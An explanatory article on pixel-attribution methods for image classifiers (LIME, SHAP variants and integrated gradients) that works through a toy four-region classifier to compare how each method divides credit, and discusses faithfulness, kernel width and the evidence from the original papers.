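# SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on image classifiers: cost, faithfulness and what pixel attributions can show

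## What a pixel attribution is

Pixel attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. An attribution method gives each pixel or patch of pixels a number, called an attribution, for its share in a given output for a given image. A heat map of these numbers drawn over the image is an attribution map, which many researchers call a saliency map. Three of the best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, date from 2016 and 2017.

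People want attribution maps because a classifier can reach the right label for a poor reason. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical models that respond to chest tubes and portable radiographic markers instead of signs of disease. Such a property, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious feature. Accuracy on test images that share the same correlation would not reveal the problem, but a map that highlighted the chest tube might.

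### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a small example with a 2×2 greyscale image, represented by four numbers, and three classes, "cat", "chicken" and "dog". The model has one weight for each pixel in each class, twelve in all, and one constant per class, called the bias. To score "cat", it multiplies each pixel value by the matching cat weight, then adds the four products and the cat bias. If the pixel values are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0 (0 for black, 1 for white), the cat weights are 1, 2, 1 and −1, and the cat bias is 0.5, then the cat score is 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.

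A raw score like this is a logit. It can take any value, negative ones included, so a last step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three classes, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

If the logits for cat, chicken and dog are 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It never changes the ranking of the classes.

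Real classifiers compute the logits from the pixels through many layers of weighted sums, most of them followed by a simple nonlinear function. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, three per pixel.

A backward pass starts at a chosen score and works back through the layers to the pixels, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. The result is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each input number alone changed very slightly. In the two-by-two case, the gradient of the cat logit is the list of cat weights. The second pixel has the largest weight, 2, although it is black and adds nothing to the score. A gradient measures the score's sensitivity to a small change in a pixel, which may differ from what the pixel's current value contributes.

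Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps directly from gradients. They took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, computed the gradient of one class score, and assigned each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel on the map changes the score a lot. Each map requires a single backward pass.

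### Logit or probability

The class score that a map explains can be either the logit or the probability, and the two can produce quite different maps of the same image.

Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits. In a related experiment, they generated images that maximise a class score and noted that an optimiser can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the scores of other classes. A probability also changes less with its logit as it approaches 1. The rate at which p₁ changes with its own logit is p₁(1 − p₁), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. For a very confident prediction, the gradients of the probability are therefore nearly zero, and a map made from them shows little.

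Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the case for explaining probabilities rather than logits. If brightening a pixel raises all the logits by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, yet the pixel would appear influential in a map of the logit's gradient. Two separately trained networks could even give the same probabilities for every input near an image and still produce very different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas conclude that integrated gradients should explain the probability, and that logits suit methods whose gradients vanish at high confidence.

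*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports contrary evidence for methods that integrate gradients, which localised better in its tests when they explained logits. This does not refute the algebra, since localising well and being unaffected by irrelevant shifts are separate desirable properties, but it leaves practitioners without a settled rule. Anyone comparing two maps has to check first that both explain the same quantity.

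### Attributions, baselines and superpixels

Saying that a pixel contributed to a score means comparing the score with what it would have been without the pixel. There is no natural way to remove a pixel from an image, so something has to replace it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, includes this comparison in its definition of attribution. For a network F, an image x of n numbers and a second image x′, the attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to x′.

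The second image is the baseline, the pixel values that stand for "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues propose a black image for object recognition, because the network's prediction for it is close to neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other choices in use, including the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image.

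Some methods score single pixels and others score patches called superpixels. A superpixel is a connected group of similar pixels, such as a stretch of sky or one side of a dog's face, that a segmentation algorithm finds beforehand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes an image with one digit per superpixel, which is 1 if the patch appears as in the original and 0 if it is greyed out.

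A photograph with grey holes in it is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images in an ordinary training set. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that this makes it hard to interpret a change in the model's score after someone alters pixels. The score may drop because the missing pixels mattered, or because the training set had no images with holes.

### The four-region example

A toy classifier small enough to check by hand will serve for comparing the methods. It divides a photograph into four regions, a, b, c and d. Each has a value from 0 (hidden, so that the baseline stands in its place) to 1 (fully shown), with faded versions in between. The class score is

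f = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6a²bc.

Region d does not appear in the formula, so the classifier makes no use of it.

| Regions shown | Class score |
|---|---|
| all four | 0.9 |
| all but d | 0.9 |
| all but b | 0.3 |
| all but c | 0.3 |
| all but a | 0.1 |
| none | 0.1 |

The full image scores 0.9 and the baseline 0.1, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to divide among the regions. Attributions that add up to exactly this difference satisfy completeness. Region a adds 0.2 by itself, and the other 0.6 appears only when a, b and c are all visible. Nothing about the classifier determines how to divide this 0.6 among the three regions.

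Squaring a changes the score only when a is partly faded, because a hidden region has value 0 and a fully shown one has value 1, and 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. With a at half strength and the other regions fully shown, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.35. Without the square, it would be 0.5.

### Location, reliance and the effect of a change

People tend to draw three conclusions at once from a heat map: where the object is, what the model relies on, and how the score would change if a region were altered. One of these conclusions can be right while another is wrong.

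An object's location is a fact about the photograph, and attribution maps overlap with it a good deal, but only loosely. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with high gradients to lie on the object, and they tested this by using their maps to draw boxes around objects for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winning entry, which unlike theirs had learned from marked object positions, reached 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues warned that a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. A map may also spread beyond the object. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly for which the map also picks out the leaf, and they defend this because context can contribute to a prediction. In the four-region example, region d could contain most of the animal without changing the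 score.

Model reliance is a fact about the classifier, namely how far its output depends on a given part or property of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. This classifier relied on the background, but a model can also rely on a property that has no particular location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so a list of present and absent patches can't express it.

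How much a region affects the score depends on what replaces it and what else is visible. Replacing a region with grey paint may change a wolf classifier's score by a different amount than replacing it with green grass. Revealing region a of the toy classifier raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3 if b and c are hidden and from 0.1 to 0.9 if they are visible, but an attribution map gives region a only one number. Sarpong and Commey therefore distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which concerns the effects of an outside intervention on a feature. In their account, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these have a causal meaning only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

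### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its two main terms also apply to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, so an attribution map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relies on.

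Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a good example of a map that looks plausible but explains little. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, she shows a map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and a map of the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. Anybody shown only the husky map would find it sensible. Rudin argues that maps of this kind tend to follow edges, so they could be identical for every class even if the model were always wrong, and that readers can't see this when a paper prints only the map for the correct class. Her figure uses attention maps, not LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it happens with those three methods.

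The wolf classifier is the reverse case. A map that highlights the snow is faithful to that model, even though snow is not what makes an animal a wolf.

Nobody can therefore establish faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

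It is less clear what to measure instead. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks while the ground truth remains an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved and notes that researchers use different indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions. Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong standard anyway. Rudin observes that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the model itself, and Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

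They also identify, without endorsing, an assumption behind heat maps in general, which is that the parts of an input contribute independently. The assumption fails for the toy classifier because b contributes nothing without a and c. A map with one number per region cannot show this dependence.

### Three methods and their critics

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) greys out random sets of superpixels and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. It assumes that an explanation only needs to match the classifier on images close to the one being explained. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each region its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the region's marginal effect on the score over all orders in which the regions can be added. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line of images from the baseline to the photograph,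 and its inventors justify it by the formal properties it satisfies. Sceptics, including Rudin and Clark and colleagues, argue that a map from an established method can look right without showing what the model relies on.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that many disagreements between methods come from choices that users rarely see. For images, one choice is which unit to score. LIME scores superpixels, integrated gradients scores pixels, and SHAP can score either. Another is what replaces the missing parts of an image, which may be grey, black, blurred or taken from other photographs. LIME and SHAP switch whole regions on and off, while integrated gradients fades in the entire image at once, so only integrated gradients would register the square in the toy formula. Integrated gradients also needs access to the model's gradients, while LIME can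 work from the classifier's outputs alone.

Each set of choices amounts to a rule for dividing the 0.6 points that a, b and c add only together. Sceptics ask whether a reader who has the shares, but not the formula, knows how the classifier works.

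## How LIME explains an image with superpixels

LIME's attributions are the weights in its fitted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method around three requirements. An explanation has to be small enough to read, since nobody can take in several hundred weights at once. It has to match the classifier's behaviour near the image being explained, which they call local fidelity. It also has to work for any classifier, including future ones, so the method can use only the classifier's outputs.

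A short explanation of a whole network would almost certainly be wrong, but one that covers only how the network responds to variations of a single photograph is more likely to be right, much as a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The explanation holds only for those variations. A patch may matter for one image but not to the model in general, or the reverse.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's local fidelity on models simple enough to inspect. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to using at most ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small text models, but the paper has no equivalent test for images.

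### From photograph to weighted sum

LIME first divides the image x into m patches called superpixels. It then draws many random lists z′ of m digits, where 1 means a patch is shown and 0 means it is hidden. For each list, LIME builds the corresponding image z, runs the classifier on it, and records z′ and the class score f(z) in a table.

Altered images that resemble the original count for more. LIME weights each one by an exponential kernel,

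π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance between the two images and σ is the kernel width. At a distance of σ the weight is about 0.37, and at twice that distance it is about 0.02.

The last step is to find the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g matches the classifier near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The framework allows other kinds of explanation, such as small decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues use weighted sums, in which each visible patch adds its own weight. For these, L is the weighted squared error,

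L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

with one term per altered image. Ω is zero if at most K patches have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise, so it acts as a strict limit on length.

Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the search with a procedure called K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. When the penalty is large enough, every weight is zero, and as the penalty is reduced, patches begin to get nonzero weights. K-Lasso uses this sequence to select K patches, then drops the penalty and refits their weights by least squares.

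Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate LIME on a photograph to which Google's Inception network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME produced a separate explanation of ten superpixels for each class. The one for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, and they conclude that the fretboard caused the network to mistake an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they judged the explanation by eye, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

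### Where the common software departs from the paper

The image software most people know as LIME differs from this description at nearly every step. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes its default settings, and the LIME package's documentation gives further details.

| Step | 2016 paper | Image package by default |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard algorithm | quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position |
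| Fill for hidden patches | grey | the patch's own mean colour |
| Sampling | a random number of patches, then random patches | each patch shown with probability 1/2 |
| Altered images | 15,000 in the simulated tests on text | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine, between the lists of digits |
| Regression | K-Lasso | ridge regression |

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The package's default limit is 100,000 superpixels, so in practice every patch keeps a weight. The package shortens the explanation only when drawing it, by default outlining at most five patches, all with positive weights. It leaves out patches that count against the class unless the user asks for them.

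The change in sampling also affects how close the altered images are to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui found that quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. If each of 60 patches has an even chance of being visible, about 99 in 100 altered images show between 20 and 40 of them, and almost none have only one or two hidden. The kernel corrects little of this, because it gives an image with half its patches hidden a weight of about 0.5, against 1 for the untouched photograph. The LIME paper's scheme varies the number of visible patches more widely, so it includes more lightly altered images.

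### LIME on the four-region example

The toy classifier has only 16 combinations of shown and hidden regions, so there is no need to sample. If all 16 count equally, which corresponds to a very wide kernel, the best weighted sum is

g = −0.05 + 0.35a + 0.15b + 0.15c + 0d.

Each slope is the average score of the images that show a region minus the average score of those that hide it. The eight images that show region a average 0.45 and the eight that hide it average 0.10, so its slope is 0.35. For region b, the averages are 0.35 and 0.20, so its slope is 0.15. Region d doesn't affect the score, so its slope is zero.

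| Shown among a, b and c | Classifier | LIME's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| only a | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| only b, or only c | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a and b, or a and c | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| b and c | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| all three | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, with a first, b and c tied, and d last. The fit is worst for the full image, which is the one LIME is supposed to explain. It predicts 0.60 instead of 0.90. The four slopes add up to 0.65, although the difference between the full image and the baseline is 0.80. LIME doesn't guarantee completeness because it minimizes the average error over many altered images, without requiring the sum to be exact for any one of them, including the original.

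The slopes are also easy to misread. The package's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, presents the weights as amounts to subtract from the predicted probability. In its example, removing two words with weights of 0.14 and 0.11 lowers a document's probability by those amounts. Read the same way, region b's slope of 0.15 implies that hiding b lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75, but the score actually falls to 0.30. The slope is an average over all cases. Hiding b lowers the score by 0.6 in the quarter of cases where a and c are both visible, and has no effect in the rest.

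Garreau and Mardaoui derived a general version of this result for a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the fill. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a weight of 1 and all others 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. The toy formula's 0.6 requires three regions, so each gets a quarter of it, 0.15. Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring, because the relevant patches share the credit equally and the others get none. But the total shrinks quickly as p grows. If a shape crosses ten superpixels, each gets about 0.002, or 0.02 altogether, even though the detector's output goes from 0 to 1. Weights that small could be hard to distinguish from the random variation caused by using only 1,000 altered images.

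LIME does much better on a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a superpixel's attribution is then the sum of its pixels' individual values, where each value is the model's weight for that pixel times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. The kernel width doesn't affect the result. In the two-by-two "cat" example, with each pixel as its own patch and black as the fill, the attributions would be 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, which are the pixels' actual contributions to the score.

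Because of this result, they compared LIME with integrated gradients, which is also exact for such models. They summed integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the two methods' top five superpixels on 1,000 photographs for each of three large networks. The overlap, which is the number of superpixels both methods chose divided by the number either chose, was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. On small images, it rose to 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer. The two methods therefore agree far more than chance on large networks but still pick noticeably different superpixels.

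### Kernel width

The kernel width determines which altered images most influence the fit, and no setting is obviously correct. The table gives the toy classifier's slopes for a very wide kernel, the package's default width of 0.25 and a very narrow kernel. It leaves out the small effect of the ridge penalty. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the score that the sum reproduces.

| Kernel | a | b | c | d | Intercept | Full image | R² |
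|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| default, 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| very narrow | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the original and the four images with a single hidden region affect the fit. Each slope equals the drop in score when that region alone is hidden. The prediction for the full image becomes exact, but the slopes add up to 2.0, because the 0.6 points that need a, b and c together are counted in full for each of them. At the default width, region d gets a slope of 0.01 although the classifier ignores it. The weighted sum can't reproduce the interaction among the other regions, and a little of the resulting error goes into d's slope.

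Explanations made with narrow and wide kernels therefore measure different things, and two users can pick different widths without knowing it. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same package, has a default width of 25 instead of 0.25. The cosine distance between the original and an altered image never exceeds 1, so at that width every image has a weight above 0.999 and the kernel has practically no effect. DEEL's implementation uses Euclidean distance instead, with a default width of 45 and only 150 altered images.

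Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, show how much the closeness of LIME's samples to the case being explained can matter. Their experiments use synthetic, text and tabular data, not images. They generated data with eight features from a six-branch decision tree. The first three features determined a case's branch, and each branch had its own rule for the outcome. With its default sampling, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the branches, even where other features determined the outcome locally. When they drew samples ten times closer to one case, LIME found its three locally important features. They advise users to choose the sampling distance deliberately.

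### Goodness of fit

A weighted sum may not describe the classifier well, even for altered images close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the misfit can be measured, since LIME already has the classifier's score for every altered image. They suggest showing users an estimate of the misfit along with the explanation.

The package's fitting function returns R² and the sum's prediction for the original image. For the toy classifier with equal weights, R² is 0.65, and the sum predicts 0.60 when the true score is 0.90, which would warn a careful user. The usual picture of outlined patches shows neither R² nor the prediction. ELI5, another library with a version of LIME, advises users not to trust an explanation if the simple model predicts the classifier's outputs poorly.

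A high R² doesn't establish that a LIME map is faithful, though a low one is a good reason to discard the map. R² measures how well the linear model matches the classifier on out-of-distribution images with patches painted over, not on ordinary photographs. It also rises as the kernel narrows, as the toy example shows, even though the slopes don't divide the score any better.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

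The best-known evidence that LIME helps people comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a wolf classifier to rely on snow, to find out whether people would notice the flaw. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently read the answers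 and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students who suspected the snow at first had also suggested other patterns. After seeing LIME's maps, the students were much more certain, correctly, that snow was the deciding factor. For this model, the maps helped people find a real flaw that many of them had missed when they had only the predictions.

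The experiment's conditions favoured LIME, however. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the flaw, a visible patch of background that a superpixel can cover and a student can name. The two mistakes among the ten photographs already pointed to it. All students answered questions about the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from thinking longer. The test also included no sound classifier, so the results don't show how often LIME's maps would make people distrust a good model. Because the flaw was planted, they also don't show whether the maps would expose an unplanned one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

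### Sepia photographs

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a flaw that superpixels cannot expose. If LIME greys out half of such a photograph, the other half is still sepia, and the score may stay high whichever half is greyed out. No superpixel stands out, because the classifier relies on the sepia tone that they all share.

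The package's default fill, the mean colour of each patch, could make this worse. The mean colour of a sepia patch is also sepia, so an image with every patch hidden would keep its tone and perhaps its score. If so, the intercept would account for nearly the whole score, and the patch weights would be close to zero. By default the package would still outline up to five patches with positive weights, however small. Drawing more samples would only estimate those weights more precisely.

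## How SHAP divides a prediction among image regions

LIME's attributions depend on the kernel width and need not satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, traced such problems to LIME's use of settings chosen by rule of thumb. They proposed starting instead from properties that any reasonable explanation should have and working out which attributions satisfy them.

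### Three properties

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations of the form

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if region i is shown and 0 if it is hidden, φᵢ is the region's attribution, and φ₀ is a starting value. LIME's weighted sum has this form. Lundberg and Lee point out that five other methods share it, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score back through a network one layer at a time.

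Local accuracy requires g to equal the classifier's score for the unaltered image. If φ₀ is the baseline's score, this is the same as completeness.

Missingness requires an attribution of zero for anything absent from the input. This can matter for a table with empty cells, but every superpixel of a photograph is present, so the property doesn't constrain attributions for images. Region d should get zero because the classifier ignores it, not because it is absent.

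Consistency requires that if revealing a region adds at least as much to one classifier's score as to another's, whatever else is visible, the region's attribution must be at least as large for the first classifier as for the second. For example, adding 0.1b to the toy formula makes region b contribute 0.1 more in every combination, so its attribution must not fall.

According to Lundberg and Lee's main theorem, Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The theorem would mean that every other additive method, including LIME, violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

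### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out region i. |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the class score when only those regions are visible. The second bracket is the region's marginal effect, the amount it adds to the score when the regions in S are already visible. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The formula printed with the 2017 theorem has slightly different weights. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, shows that those weights can produce values with the wrong total and gives the correct weights.

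We can illustrate the formula by starting from the baseline and revealing the toy classifier's regions one at a time, in the order b, a, d, c.

| Region revealed | Regions now shown | Class score | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0.10 | – |
| b | b | 0.10 | 0 |
| a | a, b | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| d | a, b, d | 0.30 | 0 |
| c | all four | 0.90 | 0.60 |

This order credits c with 0.60 and b with nothing, although b and c play the same part in the formula. The order c, a, d, b would do the opposite. Any single order gives all of a joint effect to the region that completes it, so SHAP averages over all orders to keep the credit from depending on any one of them.

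The four regions can be added in 24 orders. Region a adds 0.20 in every order. The remaining 0.60 goes to whichever of a, b and c appears last, and each of the three is last in eight orders. The Shapley values are therefore 0.20 + 0.60/3 = 0.40 for a, 0.20 for b, 0.20 for c and 0 for d. They add up to 0.80 because the amounts in each order add up to 0.80. LIME with equal weights gives the same ranking, but its values for a, b and c are each 0.05 lower.

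If the regions of an image don't interact, each adds the same amount to the classifier's output in every order, so that amount is its SHAP value. SHAP and LIME differ only in how they divide joint effects. The two-by-two "cat" classifier has none when the fill is black, so both methods give its pixels 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.

### From LIME's regression to KernelSHAP

A photograph with 60 superpixels has 2⁶⁰ coalitions, about a billion billion, which is too many to apply the formula directly. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces the Shapley values with the right settings, and they call the resulting algorithm KernelSHAP.

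KernelSHAP keeps LIME's weighted squared error and drops Ω, so there is no limit on how many patches can have a non-zero weight. It replaces the exponential kernel with the Shapley kernel,

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where s is the number of regions shown and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of n. When s is 0 or n, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The weighted sum must then match the classifier exactly on the baseline and on the full image. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write these two requirements as constraints, which fix φ₀ at the baseline score and fix the total of the attributions.

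Van Batenburg gives a complete proof that this regression returns the Shapley values. In outline, moving a little attribution from any region j to another region i leaves the total unchanged, along with the regression's prediction for every image that shows both regions or neither, so only images that show exactly one of the two can affect the best split between them. The kernel depends only on how many regions are visible, so for any set S of the other regions, the image showing S and i has the same weight as the image showing S and j. At the minimum, a small move in either direction doesn't change the error to first order, so φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all such S. Under the Shapley kernel, the weights match those in the Shapley formula for this difference. All the differences are therefore correct, and together with the total they determine every attribution.

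For four regions, the kernel is 1/4 for images with one or three regions shown and 1/8 for images with two. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights in the average are 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other regions, and 1/6 for each S with one region. For b and d, the scores differ only when S is {a, c}, where they are 0.90 with b and 0.30 with d, so b's attribution exceeds d's by 0.60/3 = 0.20. By the same calculation, a's attribution exceeds b's by 0.20, and b's and c's are equal. Since the four attributions must add up to 0.80, they are 0.40 for a, 0.20 each for b and c, and 0 for d.

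The constraints alone wouldn't give region d an attribution of zero, even though the classifier ignores it. With the same constraints but LIME's equal weights, region b's attribution would exceed d's by only 0.15, and d would need an attribution of nearly 0.04 to make up the total.

The Shapley kernel also weights altered images differently from LIME's kernel. It is symmetric, so an image with one patch visible gets the same weight as an image with one patch hidden. As Covert and Lee describe it, KernelSHAP draws random coalitions in proportion to this kernel. With 60 patches, about 22% of the draws show or hide just one patch, and only about 16% show between 20 and 40, compared with about 99% in the LIME package. SHAP attributions are therefore in one sense less local than LIME's, because they depend heavily on images that keep almost nothing of the photograph.

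Covert and Lee prove that KernelSHAP's estimates approach the Shapley values as the number of samples grows. Because the constraints fix the total, the attributions add up correctly even when the individual estimates are still poor, so users can't tell from a correct total whether they have drawn enough samples.

### Several algorithms under one name

"SHAP" on images can refer to at least four algorithms, and their maps need not agree.

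| Algorithm | What it scores | Access it needs | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | superpixels, as usually applied | outputs only | Shapley values |
| PartitionSHAP | rectangles, split into ever smaller ones | outputs only | Owen values |
| DeepSHAP | pixels | the network's layers | Shapley values, pieced together layer by layer |
| GradientSHAP, or expected gradients | pixels | gradients | integrated gradients averaged over many baselines |

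PartitionSHAP repeatedly cuts the image into smaller rectangles, which form a tree. According to the SHAP documentation, the algorithm works recursively through this hierarchy and yields Owen values. An Owen value is an average over only the orders that keep each group's members together. Suppose a and b form the left half of the toy image, and c and d the right half. The order a, c, b, d no longer counts, because it interrupts both halves. In half of the remaining orders, c and d come last, so c completes the joint effect and gets the 0.60. In the others, a and b are equally likely to complete it. The attributions become 0.35, 0.15, 0.30 and 0. They still add up to 0.80, but c gets twice as much as b because of where the algorithm cut the image. Newer work tries to choose better groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that the common segmentations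 violate consistency properties, and *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree from the image itself.

DeepSHAP starts from DeepLIFT. It computes SHAP values for small components of a network, such as a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs, and combines them backwards through the layers with a version of the chain rule. This is fast, but the combining step treats the network as if it were linear. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the result can depend on how the network is written. Its example is a product of three inputs, and the toy classifier's joint term behaves the same way. A network that multiplies a² by b and then by c would give c half of the 0.60, and a and b a quarter each. A network that multiplies b by c first would give half to a. Both networks compute the same score for every image, so Shapley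 values for the whole function would be the same for both.

GradientSHAP picks a baseline at random from a set of images, and then a random point on the straight line between that baseline and the photograph. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, and averages the result over many such draws. Sarpong and Commey call a reference drawn from the training data in this way an "expected baseline". GradientSHAP is only indirectly connected to Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if each pixel's change is divided into small steps and every step is treated as a separate player, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the steps shrink. GradientSHAP therefore reflects the model's behavior at intermediate brightness levels, which KernelSHAP does not evaluate.

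### The evidence in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP divides credit in the way people do. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to assign credit for the output of simple models. In one experiment, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's fever and cough. The model gave a score of 2 to a patient with both symptoms, 5 to a patient with only one, and 0 to a patient with neither. In the other experiment, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The group had earned one dollar for each correct answer by its highest scorer. The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the symptoms and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answers with each method and report much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

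The participants knew the whole model, so this is a better test than asking people whether a heat map looks sensible. But it tests what people consider a fair division among two or three contributors, and neither model involved an image. In the reviews that the NIPS conference (2017) published with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, one reviewer wrote that the two cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP". The reviewer suggested a case from image networks in which people's intuition might differ from SHAP. When a pattern detector finds no match and outputs zero, a person might give every pixel zero credit, whereas SHAP may give positive credit to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest, even if the image is pure noise.

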